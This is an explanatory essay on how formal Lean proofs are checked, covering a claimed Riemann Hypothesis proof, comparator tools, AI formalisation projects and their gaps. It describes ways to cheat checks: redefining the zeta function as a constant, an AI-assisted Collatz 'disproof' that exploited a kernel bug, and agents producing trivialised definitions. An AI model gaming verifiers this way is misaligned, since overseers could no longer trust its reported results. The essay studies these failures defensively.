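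Other theorems also test the definitions. Loeffler and Stoll's project included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which relies on close relatives of ζ. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have made some of these proofs fail. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, Mathlib's maintainers have also checked that the statement correctly translates the hypothesis. The experiments with temporal logic and Python give little reason to trust one person's reading of a formula, but many people have read this one, and years of further work have relied on its definitions.

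A shorter statement isn't always easier to check. Gomes and Kontorovich, in *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, published an earlier version:

`(Re s ∈ (0,1)) ∧ (eta s = 0) → (Re s = 1/2)`

Gomes and Kontorovich's statement of the Riemann hypothesis uses η, a function related to ζ whose series has alternating signs, and covers only numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. This version needs no exclusions, because the trivial zeros and the point 1 lie outside that region. But the reader has to know that η and ζ have the same zeros inside it. Gomes and Kontorovich also assume some properties of the real and complex numbers, the exponential function and the logarithm, which a reader would have to check.

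### Keeping the target fixed

A proof could cheat by changing what the names in the theorem mean. The Lean community warns that someone can override the standard definition of the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The same trick would work here. Suppose a file contains its own version of the zeta function:

`def riemannZeta (s : ℂ) : ℂ := 1`

This function is never zero, so the hypothesis is vacuously true and the proof takes one line. The printed theorem could match Mathlib's statement character for character.

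The comparator, the tool that the Lean manual recommends for high-risk proofs, detects such substitutions. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the procedure:

1. Someone the reader trusts writes a reference file that contains the theorem with the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. The tool compiles the reference file and the submission separately, each in a sandbox that restricts what its code can do, and exports the results.
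3. It compares the two versions of the theorem, including every definition that the statement uses. The constant function above differs from Mathlib's, so the tool rejects the submission.
4. It compares the axioms that the proof uses with a permitted list.
5. It runs the whole submission through the kernel again.

The guarantee holds only if the reference file and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works and the kernel is correct. The user also must not have compiled the submission beforehand, because a Lean file can run programs during compilation, and a malicious one could alter the reference file. SafeVerify, another tool that Reservoir lists, similarly compares a compiled submission with a compiled reference.

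Neither tool can judge the reference, and even a correct reference can state a question too loosely. Suppose a challenge leaves a proposition A for the solver to define and requires a proof of `RiemannHypothesis ↔ A`. The author expects A to be either "true" or "false", so that the proof settles the Riemann hypothesis. But a solver can define A as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove the equivalence immediately. Reservoir gives this example and advises an extra check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

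### The three standard axioms

Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, including a false one, and `sorry` lets an author skip a proof. The command `#print axioms` lists everything of this kind that a theorem depends on. The Lean community accepts a proof only if the list contains nothing beyond three standard axioms:

| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Treating two propositions as equal if each implies the other |
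| `Quot.sound` | Treating related elements as equal after grouping them into classes |
| `Classical.choice` | Picking a member of any type that is known not to be empty |

The list of axioms includes `sorryAx` if an author has skipped a step, and it names any axiom an author has added, such as the Riemann Hypothesis. The three standard axioms are the same for nearly every theorem in Mathlib, so a reader who has accepted them once doesn't have to reconsider them for each new proof. This makes them much easier to review than the premises of a company handbook.

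### The checks in November 2026

On 21 November, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had full confidence in the proof. The non-profit that develops Lean endorsed their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. The communities applied four criteria from a Xena Project blog post dated 12 November, eight days before the release, so they did not choose the criteria after seeing the proof.

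| Criterion | Evidence that the communities cite |
|---|---|
| The statement is correct | It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it |
| The library compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same export file |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib |
| The proof is valid | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the export |

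The export contains the definitions and proofs as plain data, so no code from Alpöge's files could run during these checks.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his own checks. Head Topics reports that he compiled all 175,187 files without errors and ran three further checkers. Nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepted the proof in about 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche did so in about 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean accepted every module, although five passed only after he raised a limit on the number of computation steps. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

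Sutherland also examined whether the proof could establish other propositions equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a check that tests the statement as well as the proof. In 2002, for example, Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent inequality that involves only the divisors of whole numbers, sums of fractions, exponentials and logarithms. If someone derives that inequality from Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, Mathlib's version can't be vacuous or weakened, and a reader can confirm this without knowing complex analysis.

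*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two checks in Sutherland's log were still running on 22 November: a recheck of the full export with Lean's standard kernel and an end-to-end check. The joint statement lists that kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, so someone else may have finished that recheck first.

The five theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the relatives of ζ that mathematicians use to study primes with a given remainder, but not for wider classes of L-functions. The generalised statement needs different exclusions from the one about ζ. For example, the simplest L-function with modulus 2, which equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), has a zero at s = 2πi/ln 2, whose real part is 0, so copying the conditions from Mathlib's statement about ζ would produce a false theorem. The communities certified only the statement and proof of the Riemann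 Hypothesis itself, so anyone who relies on the generalised version should examine its statement separately.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. As unwire.hk explains, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already released a draft that explains the methods. People need such explanations to learn from the proof, even if they already accept the theorem.

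### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof can be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at the same time. Two checkers had failed together four months earlier.

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance and without any skipped steps. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda.

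The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug in a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When the kernel processed certain complicated type definitions, it dropped some of their parameters from an intermediate version and so never checked them. Someone could put an invalid expression in one of those parameters and use it to derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel, but a program can bypass that stage by sending a definition to the kernel directly. De Moura describes the bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

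On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers proposed a repair within an hour, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version came out the same day. Lean (2026) acknowledges in the release notes that the comparator had offered no protection because it relied on the same kernel.

Nanoda checked the parameters that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. The part of Kumar's proof that Lean's kernel skipped contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed this bug a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

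*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, argues for using several kernels because different versions are unlikely to share a bug. The Collatz case partly supports this, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but it also shows that an author or a model can look for a combination that gets past both kernels. Checkers can also share designs or code. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design, and according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page, another checker began as a modified copy of nanoda. The number of checkers that accept a proof is therefore less informative than how independently they were built.

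Formal proofs that take set theory for granted show that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, never accept a false proof. That would rule out the kind of mistake behind the Collatz disproof, as long as the proof about the checker is right and the compiler and hardware work properly. Both checkers accepted Alpöge's proof, which was released nearly four months after the repair to Lean's kernel, so a repeat of the July failure is an unlikely explanation for the result.

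Human scrutiny was another safeguard in July. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could tell that it cheated, and so could Claude. The post includes a bet on whether a false proof will get past both people and AI within a year. Readers can't inspect 17 million lines that way, and a false proof of something most mathematicians already believe would arouse less suspicion than a disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

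### Newly formalised conjectures

Most formal statements haven't been used for years, as Mathlib's have. Google DeepMind warns that statements without proofs in Formal Conjectures, its collection of open problems written in Lean, may contain subtle mistakes. Trying to prove a theorem often reveals a missing condition, so a statement that has been proved has passed a test that an open conjecture has not.

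The American Institute of Mathematics has a list of problems in Lean that shows the difference. The Riemann Hypothesis takes one line there, since Mathlib already defines it. The list also includes a new statement that ζ has only simple zeros, meaning that its derivative is never zero where ζ is zero:

`riemannZeta z = 0 → deriv riemannZeta z ≠ 0`

The formula doesn't exclude z = 1. In Mathlib, the derivative of a function is 0 by default wherever the function isn't differentiable, so the formula would be false if ζ(1) also defaulted to 0. It is a good translation only because Mathlib's construction happens to give ζ(1) the value −0.98. A reader who knows the mathematics but not the library can't see this from the formula alone.

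Another statement on the list is that different zeros with positive imaginary parts are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that a combination of them with rational coefficients equals zero only if every coefficient is zero. The usual conjecture is about the imaginary parts alone, and it is stronger. Suppose ζ had zeros at 1/2 + ai and 1/2 + 2ai. The second imaginary part is twice the first, so the usual conjecture would be false. But the zeros themselves would still be independent, because p(1/2 + ai) + q(1/2 + 2ai) equals zero only if p + q and p + 2q are both zero, which makes p and q zero. The Lean statement matches the English comment above it, and whether it is a mistake depends on which conjecture the list's compilers intended.

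Searching such a collection for provable statements turns up a disproportionate share of mistaken ones, because a mistaken statement is often easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new statements contain a mistake, and that a system can prove 30% of the mistaken statements but only 1% of the correct ones. It would produce about 15 proofs of mistaken statements and about 10 of correct ones. The checker would correctly accept all 25, but most of them wouldn't settle the intended conjecture. An announcement that AI has proved a newly formalised conjecture is therefore a good reason to read the formal statement again.

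Lean's developers partly avoid this problem in their benchmark, the Lean leaderboard for AI systems. They prefer problems that authors can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of new ones. Reviewers examine each new problem before adding it, and the comparator then checks the submitted solutions.

### Specifications for one system

For software, the theorem is often the hard part to read. In October 2025 Succinct Labs and Nethermind announced a joint project to verify in Lean that all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube are correct. SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, and its "chips" are components that handle particular operations. Gunton (2026) later explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Mathlib has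 no standard definition of correctness for this kind of chip, so to learn what "correct" covers, a user has to read specifications that people wrote for this system, or rely on somebody who has.

A comparison tool helps little in that situation. It can confirm that the proof establishes exactly the specification in the reference file, but the reference is as new as the proof. About half of the references in CLEVER were wrong, and the tool would have treated all of them as correct.

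Some program specifications do come close to the Riemann Hypothesis in this respect. A sorting program has to return a list that is in order and contains the same items as its input:

`Sorted(output) ∧ Permutation(output, input)`

Lean's libraries define both notions, and many proofs already use them, so a reader needs to examine little more than this line. But for the dialysis machine that must sound an alarm below 33 °C, no library can supply the threshold, the exact meaning of "below" or the place where the machine measures the temperature. Somebody who knows the machine has to check each of them.

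## Does a checked proof vouch for the text beside it?

A checked proof shows that its theorem is true, but not that a written proof published beside it is correct. The Lean proof may follow a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues trace the confusion to two tasks that share the name autoformalisation:

| | Proving a theorem | Translating a text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A formal statement that people already trust, with a written proof as a guide | A paper or a book |
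| Goal | Any proof of the statement that Lean accepts | Formal versions of every definition, statement and proof, with the same meaning |
| What can confirm success | The checker | A reader who compares the two texts |
| What success shows | The theorem is true | The theorem is true and the written proof is valid |

### How a wrong proof became a correct one

One of their examples is a small theorem about the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof claims that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that

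`p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²`

and that neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. Both claims are false. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The double root is actually 1:

`p(x) = (x + 1)(x − 1)²`

With this factorisation the theorem is easy, because x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, and a square never is.

A user gave the faulty proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. This was impossible, because a faithful translation would contain the false factorisation and Lean would reject it. The model instead found the right multiplicities and returned a correct proof.

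A correct written argument can also be missing from the Lean proof. Another of their examples proves that the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative when A is a symmetric matrix. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, with its eigenvalues as the diagonal entries, and adds up the squares of those eigenvalues. The model's Lean proof leaves A as it is and adds up the squares of its entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10, while the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments are valid, but a reader who doubted the change of basis would find nothing about it in the Lean file.

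Bastounis and colleagues explain these results by the procedure that produces them:

1. The system drafts or revises a Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide.
2. Lean checks whether the draft proves the theorem.
3. If it does, the system stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

The system uses the written proof only in step 1, and nothing compares the accepted draft with it. If the written proof is wrong, every faithful draft will fail, so the system can finish only by departing from the text.

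As AI systems get better at finding proofs of their own, an accepted Lean proof becomes weaker evidence that the written proof it came from is sound. Suppose that 100 written proofs all reach true conclusions, but 20 of them contain a serious error. A weak system might produce accepted Lean proofs from 72 of the 80 sound proofs and repair only 1 of the 20 faulty ones, so 1.4% of the written proofs it succeeded with would be faulty. A strong system might succeed with 72 of the sound proofs and 18 of the faulty ones, so 20% would be faulty, the same share as in the original 100.

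### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a motion that starts smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it does not. According to the announcement, a smooth external force can make a fluid at rest develop a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. OpenAI published the proof in a paper, along with a Lean repository. An internal system of cooperating agents had found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

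The description of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository calls its contents formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which can mean the main theorems or everything the paper proves on the way to them. Press reports did not separate the two. Scientific American wrote that OpenAI's proof had a Lean certificate, which "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair for the theorem if the formal statement is right, but a reader could easily take it to cover the paper as well.

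In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. One is in an estimate about a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and has an average of zero. The paper needs the function N⁻¹F, which also has an average of zero and whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. The estimate limits the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives:

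| | N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives are at most a constant times |
|---|---|
| Paper | the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives |
| Lean | the size of F and its first m + 5 derivatives |

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Any such F is a sum of waves with different frequencies k. Taking m derivatives multiplies the size of a wave by about kᵐ, and passing from F to N⁻¹F can multiply it by about k again. A bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F limits each wave in F to a size of about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴, so after both steps each wave has a size of at most about 1/k³. The number of waves with a frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a helper theorem that requires 1/k⁴ instead of 1/k³, so it needs a bound on one more derivative of F.

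The Lean estimate is weaker because it allows N⁻¹F to be larger. For a wave that repeats 100 times across the pattern, one more derivative makes the right-hand side about 628 times as large (2π × 100), apart from the constants. This mismatch doesn't indicate a mistake in the paper. The calculation above does lead to m + 4 given the paper's bound on N⁻¹F in terms of F, but the Lean code doesn't confirm it.

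The other mismatch changes the argument as well as the result. The paper proves that two solutions of the same fluid problem must have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between their velocities. The proof needs a limit on a quantity that combines w with the difference in pressure, in a region of radius R. The paper's limit depends on how large w is in that region, while the Lean limit also depends on how steeply w changes there. Because w can be small and still change steeply, the paper's limit does not follow directly from the Lean one.

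The paper gets its limit by citing a published theorem about Riesz transforms, which are operators that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead moves the calculation into a setting where the necessary property of these operators is easy to prove. This introduces a derivative of w, which is why steepness appears in the result. Using the cited theorem in Lean would have required proving it, so this approach probably saved work. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

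GPT-6 Astra Ultra helped describe both mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues told it which estimate worried them, and each time it reported the discrepancy after just over three minutes. They call the manual checking "delicate and highly time consuming". They do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. They expect to find more mismatches in this proof and in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

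### What the mismatch affects

The theorem still holds, because Lean accepted a complete proof that uses the Lean versions of the estimates, so those versions were strong enough. A reader still has to examine the formal statement, as with the Riemann Hypothesis. According to OpenAI's description, the theorem is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. A second theorem is much the same, but for fluids in a periodic space. These are the negative answers that the Clay Institute's formulation allows. The description doesn't mention a fluid at rest or a vortex, so anyone relying on those parts of the announcement has to read the proof itself.

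The checked proof supports the paper only indirectly. The paper's conclusion is true if the formal statement is right. Its main ideas are probably sound too, because GPT-6 Astra formalised in 17 hours what a stronger system had needed 88 hours to find, and it would be surprising if the weaker model had done that without relying heavily on the original argument. But a lemma in the paper could still be false if the Lean proof bypasses it, and other mathematicians might then use that lemma in their own work. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

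A formal proof normally contains every step, so a reader who gets stuck on the paper should be able to look up the missing details in the Lean code. But the Lean code proves the pressure estimate by a different argument, so a reader stuck there could learn a valid proof without finding out whether the paper's own proof works.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked one and people still have to check the other. The article calls the problem unlikely to be fatal. It reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, believes the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, though not the one in the paper. No corrected paper or matching Lean proof seems to have followed.

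On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI. The Indian Express reports that a sign error in one of them invalidated an argument and a construction that two others depended on, and that all three were gone from the collection a day later. Of the remaining 719 main results, 300 have Lean proofs. The proofs support those 300 results, but the manuscripts could still contain sign errors elsewhere.

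### Meta's 26 textbooks

Meta attempted the harder task of translating whole texts. In March 2026, *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al.) described how 30,000 AI agents had turned a graduate combinatorics textbook into Lean within a week. Two months later, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel et al.) presented ATLAS, a library made from 26 textbooks. Agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 500,000 lines of Lean with very little human help.

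The abstract calls ATLAS "a verified library of over 45,000 Lean 4 declarations". Most of these declarations are not statements from the books. The books contain 4,007 statements that the project set out to formalise, and Rammal and colleagues count 2,855 of them (71.3%) as successes. No book is complete, and the results vary widely:

| Book | Statements counted as formalised |
|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 (98.9%) |
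| Algebraic Geometry I | 112 of 186 (60.2%) |
| Geometry of Manifolds | 40 of 72 (55.6%) |
| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 (40.0%) |

To count as a success, a statement has to capture the book's meaning, and its proof must not directly rely on a skipped step or an illegitimate axiom. Indirect reliance is allowed. If theorem B uses lemma A, and the proof of A is just the placeholder `sorry`, then A counts as a failure but B can still count as a success, even though it depends on an unproved lemma. Lean's list of axioms for B would still show the gap.

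Three language models judged whether each statement was faithful. Rammal and colleagues write that such judges shouldn't be trusted in advance, but that human experts who inspected one of the books reached similar conclusions.

Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who criticized the project's work on other books in a discussion on the Lean community's forum. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta reported 56%, which matches the figure for Geometry of Manifolds. He could not find a statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at algebraic geometry and found that the project had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and "failed on everything else". Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in this area.

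Nugent's complaint is about what the library adds, since a theorem can repeat Mathlib and still be correct. McCarthy's is about meaning, and it fits a problem that Rammal and colleagues themselves report. Agents sometimes gave oversimplified definitions of concepts that were hard to define, such as a manifold (a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point), and the errors spread to every statement that used them.

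In an invented example, an agent is formalizing the well-known theorem that every smooth manifold fits inside a flat space of some dimension, and it defines "smooth manifold" as "flat space". The theorem becomes trivial, because a flat space fits inside itself. Lean will accept the proof, and the statement may look just like the one in the book, but every other theorem about manifolds in that library now concerns only flat spaces. A single bad definition can therefore ruin a whole book, which makes a success rate of 0% less surprising. For the same reason, errors in one book are weak evidence of errors in another. McCarthy's and Nugent's judgements are short forum comments on two difficult subjects, and Real Analysis, where Mathlib already has most of the definitions, may be much better.

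Meta doesn't seem to have answered these criticisms directly. In slides for a June talk, Meta (2026) still gives the figure of 45,000 declarations, but lists work with Lean experts on faithfulness, cheating and quality among its next steps. The original article had conceded that the code was worse than what experts write and that people would probably have to help bring it up to Mathlib's standard.

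Smaller projects suggest how much of that help a faithful translation needs. In *Lean-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formalised 430 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook and found that comparing the formal and informal versions was the most laborious step and the one that most needed human oversight. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which formalises a probability textbook, treats a review as out of date whenever the source passage, the Lean statement or a relevant helper changes. This guards against a bad definition spreading to other statements, whose meaning can change even when their text does not. The same paper warns that a helper lemma may assume the difficult part of a theorem instead of proving it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) checks each theorem that the agents claim to have finished against the textbook, the planned definitions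 and the history of the code.

Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, is trying something similar with its own library, *Tau Ceti*. AI systems write all the code, but people direct and review the plans, and every contribution goes through an adversarial review.

### A true theorem or an argument that people can follow

Whether any of this matters depends on what mathematicians want from a proof. Some mainly want to know that a result is true, with good reason. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture but could not certify all of it, so he turned to a proof assistant. Rammal and colleagues argue that human checking will become untenable when AI produces proofs faster than anyone can read them. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the overlooked part of OpenAI's announcement was that a formal proof came out with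 the paper, although formalisation had been excruciatingly tedious until very recently.

A theorem can also be useful to people who never read its proof. Kevin Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib*, a discussion among Lean users, asked what would be wrong with letting AI write long, ugly Lean proofs of known theory. He needed many facts about elliptic curves for his formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and progress by hand was slow. A Lean proof can build on such facts even if their own proofs are badly written.

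Other mathematicians regard true theorems as a by-product. In a lecture in October, Terence Tao described open problems as lighthouses, which help people to explore mathematics but are not the destination. Failed attempts can teach more than the solution, so mathematicians may learn less when a machine goes straight to the answer. He called the blind pursuit of problem-solving alone "actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term. In September, 25 Fields medallists initiated a declaration that likewise puts conceptual understanding first and warns against the mass production of "true/false" statements. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, also complains that companies release large numbers of proofs that nobody wrote for human readers and leave researchers to check them without pay.

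The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, whose signatories include Tao, warns that automated methods can produce arguments that are wrong but hard to tell from correct proofs. It extends this warning to formalisations, where it says the difficulty lies in translating between what the computer holds and what people read. Vels (2026) reports in *AI in math* that the declaration, without calling for a ban, recommends that researchers disclose how they used AI, cite their sources carefully and always have a person who is responsible for the result. The Dutch mathematician Jim Portegies told Vels that referees used to leave accuracy largely to the authors and concentrate on whether a result was interesting. That division of labour fails if a model wrote the paper and the person submitting it has not checked it.

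Bastounis and colleagues grant that a Lean proof alone has some value, since everyone would like to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. They worry mainly that people will accept a wrong written proof because a Lean proof accompanies it. Readers would then misunderstand why the theorem holds, and future models would learn the same mistake. In this respect, a Lean proof with no paper, like the one Alpöge released for the Riemann Hypothesis, is safer than one with a wrong paper because it can't mislead readers about the argument, though it doesn't explain the argument either.

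The two camps disagree less about Lean than about what should happen after it accepts a proof. Lean's acceptance is enough for someone who wants to use the theorem as a step in another proof, but someone who wants to extend the method also has to understand it. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result depends on an external force, so a mathematician who wonders whether a fluid could break down without one needs to understand how the vortex works. Even Buzzard, who saw a use for ugly proofs, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. These positions are consistent, because mathematicians can use a Lean library without reading its proofs, whereas a paper's only purpose is to be read.

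Publishing a paper whose steps match the Lean proof would satisfy both camps, but it takes more work than producing either document alone. A list that pairs each lemma in the paper with its Lean counterpart and shows where the two differ would take less work. For the Navier–Stokes paper, one entry would record that Lean confirms the estimate only with m + 5 derivatives, and another that the paper's pressure argument has not been formally checked.
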